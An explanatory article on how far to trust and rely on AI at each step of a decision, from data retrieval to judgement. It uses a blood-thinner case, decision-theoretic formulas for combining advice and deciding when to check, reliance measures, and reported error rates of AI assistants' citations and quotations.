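# How far to trust AI at each step of a decision, from finding data to making judgements

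## Trust, reliance and the steps of a decision

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's expectation that an AI system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is acting on the system's output. Psychologists and engineers have studied both for decades, at first among pilots, ships' crews and the operators of industrial plants, and more recently among chatbot users. The central problem is still largely that people follow machines when they are wrong and ignore them when they are right, and both mistakes cause harm.

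How far a person should rely on AI depends partly on which step of a decision it is used for. Most important decisions involve finding data, processing them, interpreting the results and choosing what to do. The common advice to trust AI with data but not with judgement helps only people who can tell data tasks from judgement tasks, and the order of the steps is a poor guide to the difference.

A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool and clot in the heart, might ask an AI system whether to take a blood thinner. The drug lowers the risk that a clot will travel to the brain and cause a stroke, but it makes bleeding more likely. The system works in four steps. It retrieves the patient's medical record, including a note of a bleed some years ago. It computes the patient's risk of stroke. It interprets the old bleed, either as a sign that the patient bleeds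 easily or as an isolated event whose cause is gone. Then it recommends for or against the drug. The patient can accept all four outputs, reject all four, or accept some and question the rest.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Most research on trust in AI starts from a definition published in 2004. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means that the person stands to lose something if the agent fails. A patient who planned to recompute the stroke risk by hand anyway would have little need to trust the AI's figure.

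Researchers had by then used the word "trust" to mean several different things. Some meant an expectation. Others meant a willingness to act, as in the most widely used definition of the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. A few meant the state of being at risk. Lee and See organized these meanings using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The distinction matters because other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. A patient may believe an AI's recommendation but not fill the prescription because the drug is expensive.

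People can also rely on AI without trusting it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students found human teachers more credible but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody was watching. One called it terrible at mathematics but the only option at two in the morning. Because the study drew on eight volunteers' accounts of their own habits, it can show that this happens but not how common it is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists everyday motives other than trust that affect reliance, including saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do.

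In a recent review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish actual trustworthiness, the properties that make a system worth trusting, from perceived trustworthiness, the properties people think it has. Engineers can build actual trustworthiness into a system, but they cannot program perceived trustworthiness, because people infer it from whatever cues they notice. Perceived trustworthiness influences how much people trust a system, and that trust may or may not lead to trusting behaviour. In one cross-cultural preprint described in the review, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. A survey question about trust in AI would have missed the AI advisers' influence. Usage figures are also a misleading measure of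 trust, because people often use AI without trusting it.

Everett and colleagues also distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is honest and ethical, or at least whether people think it is. Performance is nearly all that matters for the stroke calculation, but for the recommendation the patient might reasonably also want to know whether the company behind the system earns money from sales of the drug.

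Some philosophers argue that we shouldn't speak of trusting AI at all. They think genuine trust holds between people, because it depends on the other party's good will or on commitments that the other party can recognise, and software has neither. On this view, one can rely on an AI system only much as one relies on a chair. They may well be right about trust in its fullest sense, but people do treat AI systems as things to trust. In a preprint that the same review cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say the same of the moon. And if the recommendation is wrong, a patient who merely relies on it will come to the same harm as one who trusts it.

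### When trust and reliance fit the system

More trust in a system is better only up to the level its reliability justifies. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in a system's quality barely changes the person's trust. Another property, specificity, is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Someone with high functional specificity trusts each sub-function according to its own record, rather than having a single level of trust for the whole machine.

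Functional specificity matters most when a decision is made in steps. A patient who trusts "the AI" equally at every step will trust it too much or too little for at least one of them, unless the system is equally good at retrieving, computing, interpreting and recommending. Everett and colleagues reach a similar view from research on attitudes, writing that the question of whether people trust AI needs to be replaced with "Trust which AI to do what?"

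Reliance has its own standard, which applies case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that researchers still measure it in several incompatible ways, though the basic terms are fairly settled. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires a person to tell good outputs from bad ones and act accordingly.

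Writing about automation in general in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance misuse; underreliance is called disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

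Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If a system is right nine times in ten, and a user knows this and always follows it, the user's trust is calibrated, but the user still overrelies on the system in the one case in ten when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis add that a person who accepts everything from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying with it. Agreement with an AI is also a weak measure of reliance because the person might have given the same answer anyway. Most of the experiments in their review therefore used a sequential design, in which participants answer alone, see the advice and answer again. Nearly all of them recruited novices, so the findings may carry over poorly to professionals.

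Researchers disagree about whether overreliance or underreliance is worse. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives priority to overreliance because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give a wrong dose, whereas caution is usually safe. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) counters that underreliance can do as much harm and gets less study. The blood thinner example shows why neither is always worse. If the AI has correctly recommended the drug, refusing it out of caution leaves the patient at risk of a stroke that treatment might have prevented. Which error is safer depends on what happens to a person who does nothing.

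### Four stages, each with its own level

The standard way to break such a decision into parts comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions:

1. information acquisition, which is gathering the data;
2. information analysis, which is working out what the data mean;
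3. decision and action selection, which is choosing among the options;
4. action implementation, which is carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The same AI might fetch the patient's record without being asked, compute the stroke risk only on request, and have no part in choosing the treatment. At the selection stage alone, a system could list the options, recommend one, or go ahead with its own choice unless somebody vetoes it.

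In the blood-thinner case, retrieving the record is acquisition. Computing the risk and interpreting the old bleed are both analysis, because in the model a diagnosis counts as analysis as long as the person still decides what to do about it. The recommendation is selection, and implementation is left to the patient, who takes the tablet or doesn't. The line between analysis and selection also separates information support, where AI gathers or organises evidence and leaves the conclusion to the person, from decision support, where it recommends a conclusion or an action. Interpretation can be information support, if the AI lays out the evidence about the old bleed for the patient to consider, or decision support, if it tells the patient the bleed is harmless.

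Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use a related idea, the degree of automation, which rises when a system does more within a stage or also does part of a later one. In their example, a master alarm that signals only that something is wrong has a low degree of automation. An alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree, and a system that also advises the operator how to respond has a higher one still. Experiments can test whether people check their machines less as the degree rises.

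Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a tool for deciding what to automate. Their primary test was the effect on human performance, and their secondary tests were the automation's reliability and the consequences of a bad outcome. They reasoned that automation changes the work left to people as well as removing some of it. A patient given a finished recommendation has a different job from one given a well-organised record, even if both make the same choice.

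Many newer schemes reduce all this to one number. *Data Agents* (2026) borrows the levels of the driving-automation standard to grade AI systems that manage, prepare and analyse data, from L0, where people do everything by hand, to L5, where the system would invent new methods on its own. A single grade is useful for comparing products, but less useful to the patient, who needs to know how much the system has taken over at each stage.

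The four-stage model has critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can fail to match observation in real settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simplifying some parts of the account and elaborating others can meet some of these concerns. The criticism applies most strongly to predictions about behaviour. The model works well as a list of the jobs that somebody has to do before a patient takes a tablet, as long as the jobs are not expected to come in strict order, since most people who find a puzzling note about a bleed will go back to look for more records.

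### What makes a task data or judgement

The stages describe what kind of work a task involves. Three other features of the task are a better guide to how far to trust AI with it than a rule based on stage, such as trusting AI more at acquisition and less at selection.

One difference between the steps is whether an agreed answer exists. Competent people who read the same record will give the same date for the old bleed, but they may well disagree about what it implies.

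The answers also differ in how soon and how easily someone can check them. The patient can confirm the date in a minute by opening the record. It may take years to tell whether the recommendation was good, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence. A patient who takes the drug and never has a stroke might not have had one without it.

The last feature is how much the answer depends on the user's values. Two patients with identical records can reasonably choose differently if one most fears a disabling stroke and the other a serious bleed.

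A data-level task has an agreed answer that someone can check soon and easily. A task is judgement-level if its answer has at least one of three features: it is disputed, it is known late, or it depends on values. The table applies these features to the blood-thinner decision and adds two tasks that the case summary left out.

| Task | Stage | Agreed answer? | Quick, cheap check? | Depends on values? |
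|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to search for | Acquisition | No | No, since omissions are hard to see | Partly |
| Finding the date of the old bleed | Acquisition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing the stroke risk | Analysis | Yes, given a formula | The arithmetic, yes; the forecast, no | Little |
| Interpreting the old bleed | Analysis | Often disputed | Rarely | Little |
| Recommending for or against the drug | Selection | No | No | Heavily |
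| Looking up the standard dose | Selection | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

Acquisition includes deciding what to look for, which is mostly judgement, even though acquisition looks like the safest step to hand over to AI. A patient who asks the AI about the dangers of blood thinners may get an accurate list of bleeding complications and still come away with a lopsided picture, because the question never mentioned the strokes that the drugs help prevent. Checking each item on the list would not reveal the problem. Everett and colleagues report that people tend to search with AI in biased ways, which can foster inaccurate beliefs.

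The standard dose of a drug is the reverse case. Choosing a dose is formally a choice of action, so it belongs to the selection stage. But once the patient and doctor have picked the drug, the usual dose is nearly data, because anyone can look it up in the prescribing information. That changes when the patient differs from the people for whom the standard dose was set, because a doctor then has to judge whether it applies at all.

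Tasks within a single stage can differ just as much. The stroke risk and the old bleed both belong to analysis, but a second calculator can check the stroke risk arithmetic, while two specialists may never agree about the old bleed. Even the stroke risk is a mixed case, because the calculation is data but nobody can confirm the forecast for this particular patient on the day of the decision.

The interpretation and the recommendation are both judgement-level tasks, but for different reasons, and the patient should handle them differently. Doubt about the bleed is mostly about facts, so an old test result or a specialist's opinion could reduce it. The recommendation also depends on how much a stroke matters to the patient compared with a bleed, which no further test can settle. The AI has to assume some answer to that when it makes a recommendation, whether or not anyone has asked the patient.

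## How much weight an AI output deserves

The weight an AI output deserves depends on how reliable it is compared with what the person would use instead, usually their own judgement. If the output is a yes or a no, the person has to pick one answer, but if it is a number, they can choose a value between the AI's and the alternative. In both cases they can also spend time or money on a check before acting.

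### Choosing between two yes-or-no answers

If a person and an AI system disagree about a yes-or-no question, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, the person should follow whichever is more likely to be right on this case. That may not be the one that is more accurate on average.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system both judge whether the cause of a patient's past bleed has gone. In this invented example, the AI is right for 95% of patients with ordinary histories and the doctor for 80%. For patients with unusual histories, the AI is right 55% of the time and the doctor 75%. If four in five patients have ordinary histories, the AI is right 87% of the time overall and the doctor 79%. A doctor who deferred to the AI only on ordinary histories would be right 91% of the time, which is better than always deferring.

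That gain depends on whether the doctor can tell the two kinds of patient apart. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the errors are random, a person does best by always following whichever is better on average, the AI or their own judgement.

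In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally define an ideal decision-maker as one who chooses the recommendation with the higher expected payoff, given everything visible about the case. Always following the better party gives the baseline score, 87% in the example. Choosing as well as possible case by case gives the benchmark score, 91%. The difference, four percentage points, is the most that choosing between the two parties can add.

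Payoffs matter because accepting a wrong output is rarely just as bad as rechecking a right one. Suppose an AI finds no mention of a bleed in a patient's record, and it has a 90% chance of being right. If missing a bleed is ten times as bad as a needless second look, accepting the AI's answer has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for looking again. The patient should therefore look again, even though the AI is probably right.

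Guo and colleagues also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on whether the AI turns out to be right, which nobody knows at the time. A doctor who accepts an AI answer with a 95% chance of being right over their own answer with an 80% chance has decided well, even if the AI turns out to be wrong and the definition counts the choice as overreliance. The definition is still a reasonable way to describe what happened, but the doctor can't use it to decide beforehand.

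### What stated confidence can and cannot tell

To apply the rule, a person needs the probability that the AI is right on this case, and some systems attach a figure to each answer. Confidence calibration is the match between those figures and the facts. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(answer is right | stated confidence = c) = c.

If an AI is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure how far an AI departs from this by sorting its answers into bands of similar confidence. They take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

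Calibration is different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two systems each get 80 answers in 100 right. The first attaches 80% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a user find the 20 wrong answers. The second attaches 99% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, since the answers marked 90% are never right, but a user who has noticed the pattern can reject every mistake. Relabelling the figures would fix the second system's calibration, but it wouldn't help a user find the first system's mistakes, because that system's figures are all the same.

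A standard measure of this ability to separate cases is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1.

Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration for particular groups. If the AI in the doctor's example attached 87% confidence to every answer, it would be calibrated across all patients. But it is right only 55% of the time for patients with an unusual history, and a doctor who compared its 87% with their own 75% for these patients would mistakenly defer to it.

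### Combining two numbers

When the output is a number, such as a patient's risk of stroke over some period, the person can move part of the way towards it. Let w be the weight on the AI's estimate, so that the final estimate is (1 − w) times the person's figure plus w times the AI's. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent. The variance of the final error, which is its average squared size, is then

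(1 − w)² × var(human) + w² × var(AI).

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight that makes it smallest:

w = var(human) / (var(human) + var(AI)).

In a made-up example, the doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the AI's have one of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so the AI's weight is 100/125 = 0.8. If the doctor estimates the risk at 30% and the AI estimates it at 20%, the best combined estimate is 22%. Its standard deviation is about 4.5 points, slightly better than the AI's 5, so the doctor's less accurate estimate still helps. Weighting the two equally would give a standard deviation of about 5.6, which is worse than using the AI alone.

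Economists have used this method since Bates and Granger proposed it in 1969 for pairs of forecasts, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts. The independence assumption often fails, however. A doctor and an AI that read the same incomplete record will tend to make the same mistake, and a doctor who sees the AI's figure before forming a view no longer has a separate estimate to combine with it. With H and A for the two error spreads and r for the correlation between the errors, the best weight on the AI becomes

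w = (H² − rHA) / (H² + A² − 2rHA).

At a correlation of 0.5, the AI's estimate gets a weight of (100 − 25) / (125 − 50) = 1, so the doctor's estimate adds nothing, although it would be useful if the AI's weren't available. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that, in general, combining two unbiased forecasts helps only if their correlation is below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, which here is 5/10.

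Above that point the formula gives the doctor a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.7 the AI's weight is about 1.18, so the final estimate lies beyond the AI's figure, on the side away from the doctor's. This is because the two tend to err in the same direction and the doctor tends to err further, so the doctor's figure gives some indication of which way the AI is wrong. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that in this range the uncertainty of the result depends strongly on the exact correlation. Few doctors or patients could estimate the correlation that precisely, so using the AI's figure unchanged is safer.

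Bias also affects how much weight the AI's estimate should get. If someone knows that the AI's estimates run 10 points too high, they can subtract 10 and use the formula as before. Without that correction, the AI's average squared error is 25 + 100 = 125, and with independent errors its best weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.44. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is doubtful for something like a drug dose. Some answers shouldn't be averaged at all. If one source dates the bleed to 2015 and another to 2019, the average, 2017, is almost certainly wrong.

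People rarely know the error spreads exactly. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) addresses the long-standing puzzle in economic forecasting that supposedly optimal weights often do worse on new data than simple combinations. Weights estimated from a short record contain errors of their own. But with only two estimates and a large difference in accuracy, the weight can be off by a fair amount and still help. In the example with independent errors, any weight on the AI above 0.5 and up to 1 beats an even split, and any weight between 0.6 and 1 beats the AI alone. A doctor who knows only that the AI is clearly more accurate should lean well towards it, and one who has no idea which is better should probably average the two estimates.

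### When a check pays

Without a check, the expected loss from an output is the probability of an error times the loss that the error would cause. A check removes the part of that loss that it catches, and adds a cost of its own. A person should therefore check when

error probability × chance that the check catches the error × loss > cost of checking.

This rule favours checking a fact the AI has retrieved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gets the date of the old bleed wrong 1% of the time, that opening the record would catch 95% of those errors, that an error would do 100 units of harm, and that the effort of looking is equivalent to 0.5 units. Checking would prevent an expected 0.01 × 0.95 × 100 = 0.95 units of harm, which is more than 0.5, so the patient should open the record.

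Now suppose the AI misinterprets the bleed 15% of the time. Reading through its reasoning costs 6 and catches only 30% of these errors, because a wrong interpretation can still be plausible. The check is worth 0.15 × 0.3 × 100 = 4.5, which is less than it costs. The patient should therefore check the retrieval but not the interpretation, even though errors are fifteen times as common in the interpretation.

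That doesn't make the interpretation safe to accept. Its expected loss is still 15 units, against 1 for the unchecked date. There are several other ways to bring it down:

- **A better check.** A specialist who would catch 70% of the errors at a cost of 8 is worth 10.5, and so pays.
- **A second source.** This helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first. If the same AI, asked again, repeats its mistake nine times in ten, the chance of a catch is only 0.1.
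- **A reversible step.** A choice that the patient can undo lowers the loss. With a blood thinner this is only partly possible, since a patient can stop taking the tablets but can't undo a serious bleed.
- **No conclusion yet.** The patient and doctor can wait for an old test result, but the risk of stroke continues while they wait, and that is a cost as well.

The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a check persuades someone to abandon a correct answer. This may happen often where answers are disputed. If reading the AI's reasoning led the patient to reject 5% of its correct interpretations, at the same loss of 100, the added harm would be 0.85 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.25, nearly cancelling the check's benefit of 4.5. Opening a record to confirm a date is much less likely to cause a false alarm.

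Stated confidence is useful here if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the AI marks a fifth of its interpretations as doubtful, and half of those are wrong, compared with about 6% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 15%. But the same weak check is now worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 on a doubtful interpretation, well above its cost of 6, and only about 2 on any other, so a patient could check only the doubtful ones.

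Error rates are easier to measure for data-level tasks. Someone can compare 100 retrieved dates with the records and count the mistakes, though even finding none is compatible with an error rate of about 3%. For interpretations, there may be no agreed answers to compare them with. In the example, the check becomes worthwhile once the error rate passes 20%, and a patient who thinks the rate is "perhaps 15%" can hardly rule out a rate that high. When the error rate is this uncertain and the stakes are high, it makes sense to look for a better check rather than rely on the calculation.

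People seem to consider the stakes when they decide how much to rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, and overrely on AI less when a correct answer matters more. They contrast writing an email to one's boss, where a mistake could be embarrassing, with rating the mood of a tweet, where a mistake hardly matters.

### How errors accumulate across steps

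A conclusion that depends on several steps is less reliable than any one of them. If retrieval is right 99% of the time, the computation 95% and the interpretation 85% (again, invented numbers), the chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 80%. About one conclusion in five would then rest on a mistake, which a patient who sees only the three separate figures may not expect.

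Multiplying the accuracies assumes that errors are independent and that any single error spoils the result. The first assumption makes little difference with these numbers. All three steps would be right for 85% of patients if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and for 79% if they never overlapped. Independence could matter much more in a long process. Twenty steps, each 99% accurate, would all be right about 82% of the time if their errors were independent, but the figure could be as high as 99% if the same few cases caused every failure.

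The second assumption is often too strict. A doctor interpreting the bleed may notice that the retrieved date makes no sense and correct it, or two errors may cancel out. But an early error can also cause later ones. Developers may have measured the 85% accuracy for interpretation on complete records, in which case it doesn't apply when retrieval has missed a note.

Improving the weakest step usually helps most. Perfect retrieval would raise the total only from 0.80 to 0.81, whereas the specialist who catches 70% of the wrong interpretations would raise it to about 0.90. The easy check on the record is still worth doing, because an early error can spoil every later step, and the loss in the checking rule should include that damage. A recommendation that depends on the patient's values can't simply be multiplied in as a fourth step, since there may be no agreed accuracy figure for it.

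### Measuring whether people rely appropriately

For numerical estimates, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the adviser's that one moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), a person starts with an estimate of 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it in full. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) points out that the measure suits numerical estimates, where advice use falls on a continuous scale, rather than choices among categories.

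The average weight people give to advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) likewise found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. In the stroke example, a doctor who gave the AI a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.8 would have an error spread of about 7.2 points, better than the doctor's own 10 but worse than the AI's 5. However, these averages come from research on advice in general and may not hold for AI.

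An average weight can also misrepresent how individuals use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice between declining, adopting and compromising. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the average weight is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved 30% of the way toward the advice.

For yes-or-no answers, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first keeps their answer when the AI is wrong. Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

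Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

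| Condition | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| AI answer with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

Participants may have resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time out of stubbornness, though Schemmer and colleagues take the figure as a sign that they could recognise bad advice. Without highlights, participants switched in about 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. With highlights, the rates were 39% and 31%, which is better but still far from good. The rise in switching to correct advice was only borderline significant, and the change in resistance to wrong advice was not significant. Participants with highlights also did not reliably beat their own unaided accuracy.

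The two rates have to be read together because a change that improves one can worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations based on features alone. But they also made people less likely to resist wrong advice than if they had been given no explanation. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) notes that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer, has the opposite effect, reducing overreliance but increasing underreliance.

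People can raise their overall score for appropriate reliance without getting better at rejecting wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than not, they can do this just by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

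Researchers disagree about which cases to count when measuring reliance on AI. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the "traditional" view, which compares the person's final answer with the AI's and ignores what the person thought first. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and the remaining two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. If a person and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the case counts as overreliance under the traditional view and harmful reliance under the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. Their approach is better if the aim is to find out what the advice changed, but their rates can't show that an AI made somebody more confident in a mistake.

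Guo and colleagues divide the payoff that people lose by relying on AI poorly into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI on ten cases, and following the AI is the better choice in six of them. If the person follows it six times, but in only three of the cases where it is the better choice, all of the loss is discrimination loss because the overall rate is right.

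The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with law-school admission questions. They did better with this help than either people or the AI did alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further, and the researchers suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answers. Telling such users to trust the AI less would do little good, because they need help recognising which answers are wrong.

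Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which the AI was much better than the participants at spotting fake reviews. Even someone who chose ideally between the AI's answers and the participants' would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. The participants therefore had little chance to show good judgement about when to overrule the AI.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers about their trust and willingness to rely on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people in following them.

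### Measurement without an agreed answer

Nearly all these measures assume that somebody knows the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly used them on classification tasks in which people accept or reject a fixed answer. They found little research on what to use for generative AI, whose outputs often have no single correct version. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice, and instead studies which AI advisers people choose when the advisers agree with them on the decision, the reasoning, both or neither.

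| Measure | What it misses in general | What is left without an agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction: how often the final answer matches the AI's | Whether the person already held that answer | Agreement only |
| Switch fraction: how often the person adopts the AI's answer after disagreeing | Whether switching was wise | Influence only |
| Weight of advice | Whether moving was wise, and who declined or adopted | Influence only |
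| Overreliance and underreliance rates | What the person thought first | Nothing |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Cases where both began with the same answer | Nothing |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Which way the person tends to err | Nothing |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Why the person chose badly | Nothing, unless someone can put a value on the outcomes |

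How serious the problem is depends on why the correct answer is missing. If it is only late, researchers can compute the rates once it arrives. If experts dispute it, researchers can treat a panel's majority view as correct, but then they are measuring agreement with the panel, and a patient who sides with a well-informed minority will seem to rely on the AI badly.

If the answer depends on values, a panel can't supply it even in principle, but researchers can still score the facts behind the recommendation. They can test whether a patient notices that the AI has given double the true risk of stroke, but not whether the patient is right to fear a stroke more than a bleed.

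## How reliable AI systems are from retrieval to judgement

The blood-thinner calculations used invented error rates. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that real error rates do not rise steadily from the first step to the last. AI systems often make claims that the pages they cite do not support, yet the best systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on some kinds of question. AI systems have done badly at open-ended research, which requires deciding what the evidence shows and whether there is enough of it.

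### Finding and citing sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports one of the larger tests of retrieval. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

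The 45% counts every answer that had a serious problem with accuracy, sourcing, context, separating opinion from fact, or adding opinions the source never expressed. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, which includes answers that gave no sources. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, which the journalists understood as an error that could materially mislead a reader. An answer that was correct throughout could still count towards the 45% if its link led to the wrong page. The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were wrong, although some press coverage presented this as a study of wrong answers, including *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025).

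Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing trouble, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and in the BBC's own set of answers, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Nobody asked journalists to answer the same questions under the same conditions, so these figures can't be compared with a human error rate. The raters worked for publishers that compete with AI assistants for readers, although they did not know which assistant had written which answer.

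Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks in *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models, which searched the web and wrote reports with links. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Another AI system judged whether the page supported the claim, after the researchers had checked 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

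More searching made the citations worse. When GPT-5.4 could use its tools, such as web search, only twice, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims. With 150 uses, they supported 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from 80% to 58%. In this test, a long search was a reason to open more of the links, though a user might well take it as a sign of care.

These figures probably overstate how often the reports were false. The AI judge failed a claim if the page didn't mention it, even if the claim was true. The software also assumed that a link at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so it may have failed sentences unrelated to the link. Other tests give quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search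 on DeepResearch Bench. Onweller and colleagues drew some of their questions from this set of 100 research tasks. On another set, drawn from real Perplexity use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

### Extracting and computing

Copying a quotation is one of the simplest extraction tasks, because the right answer is on the page. In the news study, 12% of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations had a significant problem with those quotations. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

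The assistants had more trouble with simple facts that had changed over time. Not counting sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. In May 2025, after Pope Francis had died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope, and one of them included the date of his death in the same answer. Medical records pose a similar difficulty because they usually contain several old lists of a patient's medicines as well as the current one.

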